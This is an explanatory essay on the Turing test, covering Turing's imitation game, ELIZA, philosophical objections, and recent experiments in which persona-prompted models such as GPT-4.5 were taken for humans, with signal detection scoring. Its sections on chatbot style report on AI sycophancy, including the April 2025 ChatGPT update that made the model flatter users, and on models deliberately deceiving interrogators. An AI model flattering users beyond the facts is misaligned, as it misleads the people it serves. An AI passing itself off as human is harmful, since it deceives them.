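# What the Turing test measures, and whether agreeable conversation gives a chatbot away

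## What is the Turing test, and what is meant by a chatbot's conversational style?

The Turing test compares a machine with a person by conversation alone. A human judge exchanges typed messages with unseen partners, then says which one is the machine. If judges cannot reliably tell, the machine passes. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), calling it the "imitation game". Today the obvious candidates for the test are chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. Companies train them to be helpful, and many people think the resulting conversational style, courteous and quick to agree, marks them as machines.

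### The imitation game

Turing began by asking whether machines can think, but almost immediately replaced that question with a party game. He wrote that answering the original question by studying how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think" would make it a matter for an opinion poll.

The first version of the game is played by three people, without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which by asking questions. The man tries to make C guess wrong. If C asks X about the length of X's hair, and X is the man, he might answer that his hair is shingled (a short women's cut) and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help C, and Turing thought her best plan was probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help, since the man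 can say the same. The answers travel by teleprinter (a typewriter wired to another in a different room) or through a go-between, so that C can't identify the players by their tone of voice.

Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often in this game as in the game between the man and the woman. The machine is therefore compared with a human who is also pretending. Later in the paper, Turing gives B's part to a man, which produces the version most people now have in mind, where an interrogator questions one machine and one human and must say which is which. The interrogator is also called the judge, and the hidden partners are called witnesses, a word Turing himself used. Philosophers have argued ever since about what success in the game would be evidence of.

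Turing wanted to separate physical and intellectual capacities fairly sharply, and typed conversation does this. A witness may boast about strength or good looks, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. The interrogator can judge only what a witness writes, how long the answer takes, and the style of the writing, so conversational style matters to the test.

In the sample dialogue in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he explains later that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. He assumed that the machine's best strategy was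 to answer as a person naturally would.

In another imagined exchange, an interrogator questions a single witness about a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether a winter's day would do as well, and the witness objects that nobody wants that comparison. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies, "I don't think you're serious." Turing thought a machine that could keep up this kind of conversation ought to impress a sceptic. The convincing machine he pictured in 1950 turns down a request, gets a sum wrong and argues back, which does not sound much like a modern assistant.

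### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A modern chatbot produces its replies with a language model rather than from a script. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a document. *The persona selection model*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. With only this training, a model can already hold a rough conversation, because it can fill in the assistant's lines in a document written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. It can also fill in the lines of a bored teenager or a hostile stranger, since predicting text well requires imitating the many sorts of people who appear in it.

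Further training determines which character the model plays. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps behind ChatGPT. The first is instruction tuning, in which engineers train the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. This teaches it to answer requests where it might otherwise just continue the text. The next is preference training, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are rated, and engineers adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The ratings can reflect accuracy, helpfulness and safety, but also whether users like the answer, which is one way the model can become more agreeable.

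Chatbots usually write in what might be called the assistant style, which is polite, affirming, thorough, formal and even-tempered. Developers intend much of this style. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organizes the company's public description of how its models should behave around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

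A chatbot's style also depends on its prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, which can be changed without retraining the model. Developers can put standing instructions there, known as the system prompt. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT noticeably more given to flattery and agreement. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt as a quick remedy, then began restoring the earlier model the next day, which took about 24 hours. Experimenters can also change a chatbot's style with a persona prompt, a set of written instructions for the model to speak as a particular kind of person, such as a shy nineteen-year-old who never uses capital letters. A description of how a chatbot talks, or a Turing test result, therefore holds for the instructions the chatbot was given and may not hold for others.

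### Agreeable, polite, compliant, sycophantic

People who find chatbots "too nice" may be objecting to different things. An invented example helps separate them. A man shows an acquaintance a poem he wrote for his sister's wedding. He says it is the best thing he has ever done and asks for help cutting it to eight lines. The acquaintance privately thinks the poem is middling and does not understand the second verse.

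Politeness is courteous wording, such as thanks, apologies and softened requests, whatever the speaker's opinion. A polite acquaintance might write: "Thank you so much for showing me this. I'm afraid I can't agree that it's your best, and I'd rather not cut it until you've had another look at verse two." Here the acquaintance gives an unfavourable opinion and does not provide the eight lines the man wants.

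Or the answer might be, "Cut it? Don't be an idiot. It's a masterpiece." This answer is sycophantic, even though it is rude and refuses the request just as firmly. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising someone more than the facts, or the speaker's own assessment, justify.

A third acquaintance replies, "Keep verses one and four. That's eight lines." This is compliance, which means doing or answering what the other person asks without refusing, deflecting or losing patience. The acquaintance offers no thanks or praise, and the man may well feel a little hurt.

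Agreeableness is the personality trait of being warm, trusting, cooperative and averse to conflict. An agreeable acquaintance might say, "Oh, she's going to cry! You know her and I don't, so trust your ear. Verse two lost me a bit, shall we sort that out together first?" This reply still criticizes the second verse, but mildly. An agreeable person might flatter someone to keep the peace, but the trait doesn't require it.

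Some of these qualities are easier for a stranger to detect than others. Anyone reading a transcript can pick out courteous phrases and see whether a witness did what the interrogator asked. An agreeable temperament is harder to judge, because one friendly message is weak evidence of it. Sycophancy is harder still, because the "masterpiece" reply is sycophantic only if the speaker thinks the poem is mediocre, and a real admirer could say the same words sincerely. An interrogator with a few minutes could get some evidence of sycophancy by saying something false and seeing whether the witness agrees.

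*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines AI sycophancy as a tendency to validate, amplify or side with a user's assertions excessively or uncritically. The sycophancy is informational when the assertion concerns facts, as when a chatbot accepts that a sonnet has twelve lines. It is cognitive when the assertion is a judgement, such as that the user's poem is a masterpiece, and affective when it concerns feelings, such as the user's fury at a sister who didn't like the poem. Human flatterers usually want something, such as a promotion or a favour, but Du and colleagues attribute a chatbot's sycophancy to its training and design rather than to any such interest. They also distinguish sycophancy from empathy, which involves understanding another person's situation, whereas a sycophantic reply may only echo the emotion on display. This distinction seems harder to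 draw in a short typed chat than in theory.

### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

Worries about a machine's pleasing manner are much older than language models. Between 1964 and 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a conversational program that IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* counts as the first chatbot. It is named after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA* that the program, like her, could be made to "appear even more civilized", but he left open how that appearance related to reality.

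ELIZA followed rules written by its programmer and learned nothing from text. It scanned a typed sentence from left to right for keywords, some of which outranked others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I" because people who talk about everybody often have one person in mind, so the program could reply with a question about who in particular. Each keyword came with templates for splitting the sentence and recipes for assembling a reply. The template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each zero stands for any number of words, split "It seems that you hate me" into four parts. The matching recipe discarded the first part, kept the third, swapped the pronouns and added a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". When the program found no keyword, it gave an empty reply such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

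Weizenbaum's best-known script had the program respond roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would, mostly by reflecting the patient's statements back. He chose this setting because a therapist is free to seem ignorant of almost everything. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, as well as the knowledge and insight the speaker then credits to the other party.

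ELIZA's mechanism was simple, yet some people were very hard to convince that it was not human. Weizenbaum called this "a striking form of Turing's test". It was a loose test, though. He gave no figures, and in the next sentence he asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous. Later writers named the reaction the ELIZA effect, which is the tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities such as understanding or sympathy. It can persist even in people who know they are dealing with a program.

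ELIZA consistently avoided taking a position of its own, so users had nothing to argue with. By the distinctions above, though, it was not especially nice. It was hardly compliant, since its script met many questions with another question, such as "Why do you ask?" Nor was it reliably polite, since a user who typed "no" might get back "You are being a bit negative". In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user tells the program that it is not very aggressive, gives as the reason "You don't argue with me", and decides that it must be afraid. The program had no rule for disagreeing, and the user interpreted this as a rather human character trait.

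An interrogator today might take the same agreeableness as a sign of a machine. A stranger in a typing game has no particular reason to be patient or to find every remark interesting, while a chatbot's training strongly inclines it to do both. If machines show more of this than people, then niceness is a tell, an observable feature of conversation that helps indicate whether the witness is a person or a machine. But people have long supposed that machines lack warmth. Turing's list of things that doubters said no machine would ever do included being kind and being friendly. A judge who still thinks that way will take a friendly witness for a person. So agreeable conversation might expose a chatbot or help it pass, depending on how chatbots and people talk and on what judges expect of each.

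## Does the test measure intelligence, human-likeness or the judge's idea of a human?

Excessive courtesy is a poor reason for a machine to fail the test if the aim is to detect intelligence, but it may be a good one if the aim is to detect human-like conversation. Turing's paper lends some support to both readings of the test, and philosophers were already disputing his meaning in the early 1950s.

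### Turing's argument for changing the question

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a game. The two questions seem to be about different things, so the replacement needs defending, and most of his defence comes in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that this standard would stop us from crediting anyone else with thought, since nobody can become another person and check. In practice we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

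Roughly, Turing's argument is that we credit other people with thought because of what they say and do, so it would be arbitrary to demand more of a machine. Typed conversation can cover almost any field of human endeavour, so it gives a wide sample of what a witness can do. If an interrogator who is free to ask anything still can't tell the machine from the person, the interrogator has no more evidence of thought in the person than in the machine. Turing added that examiners already work this way when they question a student orally to find out whether he understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

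The claim about arbitrariness is the easiest to attack. Saygin and colleagues defend it in *Turing Test: 50 Years Later* (2000) by pointing out that we ask a stranger the way to the post office without doubting that he will understand, and wouldn't ask a dog or a lamp post. But we assume this before the stranger speaks, because we can see that he is a person. A sceptic can therefore extend the polite convention to people and still ask a machine for more evidence.

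Turing also treated passing the test as sufficient for intelligence, but not necessary. As French (2000) stresses in *The Turing Test*, many people would fail if they had to play the computer's part, and that wouldn't make them unintelligent. So even on Turing's view, a chatbot that interrogators catch by its manner may still be highly intelligent.

### Could a machine pass without intelligence?

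Some readers take Turing to be defining intelligence as the ability to pass the test. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, objected that this definition makes the test infallible, so that it becomes absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent. Saygin and colleagues describe a more modest reading, which James Moor proposed in 1976. Moor held that passing is good evidence that a machine thinks, because an interrogator can use conversation to test rigorously for nearly everything we would count as a sign of thought. Later discoveries about the machine could still change that conclusion.

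In 1964 Keith Gunderson doubted that the game shows so much. He imagined an interrogator who puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to judge whether a man or a woman is stepping on it. A box then takes the man's place and drops a rock on the foot. Gunderson thought that even if the interrogator is wrong as often as before, nobody should conclude that rocks can imitate. He also described a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" but can only show it sucking up dust. Thinking covers many abilities, and playing the imitation game is one example. John Stevenson replied in 1976 that a machine good at this game would have to be good at a great many things. That seems right if the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but it is less convincing if the interrogator spends five minutes asking about the witness's weekend.

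A different complaint is that judges are gullible. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, trace it to Gunderson and to Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, though Gunderson's rock box concerns how a machine succeeds and would fool even the shrewdest judge. Block noted that ELIZA had no intelligence at all, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A more elaborate but equally mindless program might fool almost anyone, and it seemed silly to Block to decide whether a machine thinks by how easily people are fooled. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, makes the same complaint about OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he considers the latest in a line of programs that exploit our tendency to over-attribute intelligence.

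The usual reply is that Turing's game has two witnesses. An interrogator who is inclined to see a mind everywhere will see one in both, so the inclination favours neither. But having two witnesses doesn't correct for inattention. An interrogator who finds both equally convincing has to guess, and the machine then wins half the games. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA as a check. Their interrogators usually picked the real person over ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing.

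In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) called passing the test "not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence". They argued that human cognition is not in short supply, so there is little reason to build more of it. Their argument concerns how researchers should spend their time, and one could accept it while still thinking that a pass would be good evidence of intelligence.

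Block also worried about the opposite mistake, that a judge good at spotting machines might fail a genuinely intelligent one because of its "machinish style". He wrote this four decades before ChatGPT, but a chatbot that thanks its interrogator for every question fits the description. He didn't think it would help to ask judges which witness was intelligent instead of which was human, because they might still hold the style against the machine.

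Block's best-known objection applies even if the judges are careful. Suppose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. The interrogator types a message, A. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and sends the next line, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins A, B, C and sends the line after that. The machine would converse as well as any person, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness is the programmers'.

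French replied that an hour of conversation would require at least 10^1500 strings of twenty words each, far more than there are particles in the universe, and that Turing was talking about real computers. Block had anticipated this objection and said that his machine only had to be logically possible. French also argued that the machine would be unable to answer if someone asked whether "splugpud" was a pretty word. That seems mistaken, because a complete list of what an interrogator might type would include invented words. The lookup machine is a serious problem for anyone who defines intelligence as passing the test. It is a much smaller problem for Moor, who could treat a pass as evidence of intelligence and change his mind after opening the machine and finding the list.

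The test also rewards lying, which is odd for a test of intelligence. The machine has to deceive the interrogator, while the human witness need only be honest. In Turing's first version the man was pretending too, so French thinks the modern version is almost certainly harder for the machine. A defender can say that deceiving people well takes intelligence. Turing expected a faulty machine to give itself away by choosing the wrong sort of arithmetical mistake, and choosing the right sort requires knowing how people go wrong.

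Current chatbots have to hide more than their skill at arithmetic. Jones and Bergen point out that a model must appear ignorant of things that most people don't know, since interrogators who cited a witness's lack of knowledge were often right that it was human. Feigning ignorance convincingly is a skill, but a machine that knows a great deal and doesn't hide it will do badly. This doesn't undermine Turing's argument, because failing the test proves nothing. But anyone who ranks machines by their scores will underrate those that don't hide what they know.

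### Human intelligence, or human-likeness?

Turing raised the objection that his game is too narrowly human, and called it "a very strong one". A man who pretended to be a computer would be given away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might similarly fail because it thinks in a way quite unlike ours. Turing replied only that the objection needn't trouble us if a machine does pass. P. H. Millar made the point again in 1973, arguing that the game tests for specifically human intelligence. He thought a Martian or a computer should be free to show its intelligence through behaviour that suits its own aims.

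French turned this into a method for catching machines. The interrogator first surveys the public with peculiar questions. Is Flugblogs a plausible name for a computer company, or for inflatable bags worn on the feet to cross a swamp? If somebody calls you a trubhead, should you be offended? Is a mouthful of Coca-Cola more like pins and needles or a cold shower? People have never considered these questions, but their answers follow a pattern, which French attributed to a lifetime in a human body among other people. The interrogator puts the same questions to both witnesses and picks the one whose answers are closer to the public's. French argued that only a computer that had experienced the world as we have could produce the same pattern. He concluded that nobody could repair the test so that it measured intelligence in general.

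French's argument is strong for an expert with a prepared survey, but it has been a poor guide to five-minute games with ordinary people. In 2025, interrogators who mostly made small talk took GPT-4.5, given suitable instructions, for the human more often than they took the actual human. A language model may also be better placed than French supposed, because it learns from an enormous amount of writing by people with bodies and could pick up many of their associations from it.

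Jones and Bergen call the Turing test "not a direct test of intelligence, but a test of humanlikeness". On this view, what French regarded as a defect is not one. They reason that an interrogator, whose task is to say who is human, will use whatever seems to separate people from machines. In 1950, knowledge and reasoning looked like the biggest difference, so a test of who was human was also, in effect, a test of who could think. Computers have since become very good at chess and mathematics, and the interrogators in the 2025 experiments seldom asked about such things. Many paid more attention to whether a witness talked like a person.

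Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. People can care about this without having a view on whether machines think. An employer might want to replace staff who chat with customers, and a fraudster might want a machine that can pass for a victim's relative.

One worry is that machines pass the test with superficial tricks, such as slang and missing full stops. Jones and Bergen answer that a machine in a three-party game has to seem more human than a real person, so such tricks alone could not explain success, though they might explain a failure. But if an interrogator decides mainly by spelling and slang, a machine can beat a real person on those alone.

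Human-likeness also needs a standard, because people differ so much. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that the standard is the average person, as a whole jury of judges sees it. The average person makes mistakes, so a machine must make the same kinds of mistakes. A witness with perfect spelling looks strange, because hardly anybody spells perfectly. Kabbach calls systems like ChatGPT "artificial smartness" and thinks they are unlikely to pass, because their developers aim for correct and exceptional answers. He allows that someone could train a model to err as people do. Jones and Bergen did something similar with instructions alone, telling their models to be a subdued nineteen-year-old without much knowledge of the world.

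On this reading, real people can fail too, because someone who spells perfectly and never loses patience is human but not average. Another difficulty, Kabbach notes, is that human witnesses know they are competing to seem normal. They may behave as they think a normal person would, in which case the judge is comparing the machine with a person who is putting on an act.

### The judge's response

In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks that most readers focus on the machine when they should focus on the interrogator. Turing asked how often the interrogator would decide wrongly. If he had only wanted to examine the machine's abilities, she argues, he could have given it a set of problems without hiding it, giving it a human rival or requiring it to deceive.

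Proudfoot's main evidence is a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" no less than on the thing itself. Proudfoot takes him to mean that intelligence is response-dependent, as many philosophers think colour is. *Deceptive Appearances* (Wheeler, 2020) explains that if red is response-dependent, anything that looks red to the right sort of observer in the right conditions is red. In Proudfoot's version of Turing's criterion, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no restrictions on topic. The actual-world condition excludes Block's impossible list. The criterion is again sufficient but not necessary, so a thinking machine may fail the test.

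Proudfoot's critics doubt both the history and the philosophy. Peter Millican reads the remark about emotion as a warning against prejudice. Bernardo Gonçalves objects that if the interrogator's response is what counts, engineers should build a machine that deceives rather than one that learns. Proudfoot replies that there is no reason to expect a machine built simply to deceive to do better than others. Gonçalves (2020) also argues that Turing meant the game as a thought experiment. If so, it was never a measuring instrument. The 2025 results give some support to both Proudfoot and Gonçalves. The winning machine was a general-purpose language model rather than a collection of canned remarks, as Proudfoot's reply would suggest, but it did much better with instructions on how to sound like a teenager, which fits Gonçalves's worry about deception.

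I think a bigger gap lies between Proudfoot's criterion and the game as people play it. Her criterion requires the machine to appear intelligent, while the interrogator has to say which witness is human. A witness can seem human for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. They were comparing the witnesses with their own idea of how machines and people behave. One can accept that a score reflects this idea without accepting Proudfoot's further claim that the judge's response helps to settle whether a machine thinks.

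### When does a feature distort the score?

A feature of a witness's conversation distorts the test as a measure of some quality if changing the feature changes the score the witness can expect over many games while the quality stays the same. We therefore have to choose which quality we want to measure before we can say whether a feature is a distortion.

A hypothetical machine can find the flaw in a proof within seconds and explain poems better than most critics do. It also apologizes when the interrogator insults it and gives thanks for every question, however dull. In a hundred three-party games, interrogators pick it as the human 20 times. Its engineers then rewrite its instructions so that it responds to insults with annoyance and to dull questions with short answers. It reasons as well as before, but in another hundred games interrogators pick it as the human 50 times.

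If the target is intelligence, Q hasn't changed and S has gone up by 30 percentage points, so servility had made the machine look less intelligent than it was. This holds only if the servility was just a matter of manner. Suppose the machine had also agreed with an interrogator who said that seven is an even number. Its reasoning was sound if it had worked out the truth and deferred anyway. But if it agreed because it couldn't tell, the agreement revealed a real weakness, and losing games over it would be fair.

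Suppose the target is human-likeness, measured directly by comparing the machine's behaviour with that of people. If people in such games rarely apologize to someone who has just insulted them, the new instructions made the machine more like a person. Q then rose along with S, and servility was a legitimate reason for the earlier failures. The answer could change with the choice of comparison group. The servile version might behave more like the staff of a hotel complaints line than the new version does.

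Judges can also be wrong about people. Suppose that half the human players are courteous and half are curt, but judges believe that nearly everyone is curt. A courteous machine and a curt one are then equally typical, yet the curt one wins more games. This distorts the score as a direct measure of human-likeness, because courtesy makes the machine lose games without making it any less like people. The error is worse if most human players are in fact courteous, because engineers can then raise the machine's score by making it curt, and so less like people. The same false belief can also make a courteous human player lose to a curt machine.

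A judge's false belief about how people talk does no harm if the test is meant to measure human-likeness as judges perceive it. The same is largely true of substitutability, since a fraudster's machine has to match the victim's idea of a nephew, whether or not real nephews talk that way. A win rate alone doesn't show whether a machine talks unlike people or unlike the interrogators' idea of people. Separating the two requires counting how often the human witnesses are courteous and comparing that with what the interrogators expected.

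## How do the versions of the test differ, and what does a score mean?

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators took GPT-4 for a person in 54% of games. In a later experiment by Jones and Bergen, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the games were different. In the GPT-4 games, interrogators talked to one witness at a time and could call every witness human. In the GPT-4.5 games, they talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to choose which was human.

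### One witness or two?

In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. For the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 paid participants through the website Prolific. Some served as human witnesses, and each of the others spent five minutes questioning a person, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. The researchers prompted both GPT models to act like a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. Interrogators judged the real people human in 67% of games, GPT-4 in 54%, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%.

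So a third of the real people failed, and Jones and Bergen think this reflects what interrogators now expect of machines. When chatbots were poor, interrogators could assume that any fluent witness was a person. An interrogator who knows that chatbots are fluent has reason to doubt every witness.

The two-party test resembles ordinary life online, where there is no guaranteed human to compare a stranger with. A machine's score also doesn't depend on how human another witness seems. Its weakness is that the score depends heavily on how willing interrogators are to answer "human".

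A three-party test removes that weakness because the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is a machine and so cannot call both human. The interrogator can also ask both witnesses the same question and compare their answers. But the interrogator has to divide the time between two chats, and the machine can win because the human witness is dull.

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) gave a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, both a simple test and a more demanding one. The simple test was a two-minute chat with one witness. The demanding test had two chats, lasted five minutes, began with a quiz on the instructions and paid a bonus for the right answer. When the model had a persona prompt, interrogators caught it in 18 of 41 simple games (44%) and 22 of 31 demanding ones (71%). Without the prompt, they caught it in 68% of simple games and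 93% of demanding ones.

Rahimov and colleagues give much of the credit to the second chat, but they also changed the time, the pay and the screening. The simple test was also flawed because every witness was a machine. An interrogator could have scored 100% by suspecting everybody, or zero by trusting everybody, without noticing anything about the witness. To find out whether people can tell two kinds of thing apart, an experimenter has to show them both kinds, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls failing to do so a surprisingly common mistake.

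### Does more time help the judge?

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, interrogators sat in front of two laptops and chatted with a person on one and GPT-4-Turbo on the other for as long as they liked. They took about 14 minutes on average and identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other experiments may have reported passes because their time limits were short. Their own data offer little support for this, because the length of a game did not significantly predict whether the interrogator was right. But this doesn't settle the question, since interrogators chose when to stop and would end a game sooner if the machine was obvious. The difference in results may also come from their prompt, which told the model to use formal language and answer in up to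 two sentences. Those instructions may have given the model away however long the game lasted.

Temtsin and colleagues also describe a repeat of the three-party experiment, with 205 participants and 396 games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available. Interrogators were still right less than half the time when the models had persona prompts, in 41% of games against GPT-5 and 44% against Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In the five-minute games against GPT-4.5, they had been right in only 27%. The extra ten minutes may have helped them, or GPT-5 may have been worse at playing a person.

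### What counts as a pass?

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People have often treated this prediction as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges. The organizers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death used that mark when they announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed.

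But Turing was forecasting what computers would be able to do by about 2000, not setting a pass mark. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) describes the passage as a statement of what Turing believed, and Temtsin and colleagues say that the Goostman organizers misread it as a rule for scoring. A 30% pass mark would be strange anyway, because interrogators who are right 70% of the time are telling the witnesses apart much better than chance.

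Turing himself proposed a comparison with the game between a man and a woman. Temtsin and colleagues ran that game too, and interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. With so few games, this is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So in this experiment at least, Turing's benchmark was close to the 50% that most recent experimenters use. GPT-4-Turbo failed by either standard.

A score of 50% is hard to interpret because inattentive interrogators produce it as easily as a good machine does. A small experiment can also produce a score near 50% by chance. If interrogators are right in 5 games out of 10, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

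Experimenters therefore need a control, a witness that competent judges should catch. The 2024 experiment, like the later one, used ELIZA. Jones and Bergen decided beforehand that GPT-4 would pass only if interrogators were clearly better than chance at spotting ELIZA but not at spotting GPT-4. Interrogators judged ELIZA human 22% of the time, with a margin of error from 15% to 31%, well below half. GPT-4's range was 44% to 63%, which includes 50%, so it passed.

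ELIZA is a lenient control, though. Catching a script from the 1960s shows that interrogators were paying attention, but they could still miss a small difference between a person and a good language model. In this study, they judged real people human significantly more often than GPT-4, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The paper's title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human*, overstates that result.

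### Scoring with signal detection

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way to measure how well people tell two things apart. It was developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, and it separates a person's ability to tell the difference from their tendency to favor one answer.

Under this theory, each witness in a Turing test leaves the interrogator with a weak or strong impression of humanness. Impressions vary for both people and machines, forming two overlapping bell curves. The interrogator answers "human" whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two centres.

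Nobody can observe these curves directly, but the percentages of verdicts are enough to estimate both numbers. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the general method, which for a two-party test gives:

d′ = z(humans judged human) − z(machines judged human)

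c = −½ × [z(humans judged human) + z(machines judged human)]

In the 2024 experiment, interrogators judged people to be human 67% of the time and GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. Since z(67%) is about 0.44 and z(54%) is about 0.10, d′ is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34, and c is −½ × 0.54 = −0.27. A d′ of 0 would mean that interrogators could not tell people from GPT-4 at all, and 0.34 is small. An interrogator with that sensitivity and no bias would be right about 57% of the time. The negative c means that interrogators leaned toward answering "human". For ELIZA, d′ is about 1.21, so interrogators found it much easier to tell from a person than GPT-4.

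A machine's pass rate in a two-party test means little unless we know how often people pass. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time. If they had judged real people human 95% of the time, GPT-4 would still have passed by the 50% rule, but d′ would have been about 1.54, meaning that interrogators could tell the two apart rather well.

For the published version of the paper, which has the same title, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) also repeated the experiment with undergraduates and the newer GPT-4o. Interrogators judged GPT-4o human in 77% of games and real people in 71%. This gives a d′ of about −0.19, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and a c of about −0.65. These students were much more willing to answer "human" than the Prolific interrogators.

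Three-party tests need a different formula, because the interrogator has no threshold for answering "human". The theory supposes that the interrogator compares two impressions and picks the witness who left the stronger one. The gap between two independent impressions varies more than a single impression does, by a factor of √2, so the formula becomes:

d′ = √2 × z(share of games in which the interrogator is right)

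Researchers can use d′ to compare results across formats. With a d′ of 0.34, interrogators would be right in about 59% of three-party games, so GPT-4's 54% pass rate in the two-party test corresponds to a three-party win rate of only about 41%, if interrogators form the same impressions in both formats.

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that interrogators were right in 27% of games. Since z(27%) is about −0.61, d′ is about −0.87. The negative value means they did worse than chance. Interrogators who couldn't tell the witnesses apart, or weren't trying to, would have been right about half the time. To be wrong in 73% of games, these interrogators must have been responding to some real difference between the person and the machine and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

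Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values of d′ to sampling error or to people mixing up the two responses. That makes sense when somebody is listening for a tone, because a real tone shouldn't sound less like a tone than silence does. In a Turing test, d′ could also be negative because the interrogator has a mistaken idea of how people talk and the machine fits that idea better than the person does.

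Rahimov and colleagues argue that no machine should score above 50%, and that a higher score shows the experimenters did something wrong. This would follow if a machine could do no better than copy people exactly. But a machine can also score above 50% by behaving the way interrogators expect a person to behave, and recording that result doesn't make an experiment faulty. Rahimov and colleagues are right that a score above 50% does not show the machine to be indistinguishable from a person.

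Both formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, but we can't check this from simple human-or-machine verdicts. Pooling many interrogators can also hide differences among them. If half of them always identified the machine correctly and half always mistook it for the human, the overall d′ would be zero, even though all of them were responding to a real difference between the machine and the human.

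### When the judge only reads, or is a machine

In a displaced test, the judge reads a transcript of a conversation in which someone else asked the questions. Comparing these readers with the original interrogators shows how much it helps to ask one's own questions. The format also resembles social media, where far more people read an exchange than take part in it. In an inverted test, the judge is a machine. Stuart Watt proposed this in 1996 as a way to examine a machine's understanding of minds, and he wanted the machine to draw the same distinctions as human judges and make the same mistakes. Other researchers have run the test in speech or replaced the judge with a computational comparison of human and machine text.

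Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, had human readers and GPT-4 judge 500 transcripts of two-party games. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the human readers and 36.4% for GPT-4. Reading instead of asking questions seemed to lower human judges' accuracy by about 16 percentage points. However, the readers and interrogators came from different populations, so the gap might have had more to do with who the judges were than with whether they could ask questions.

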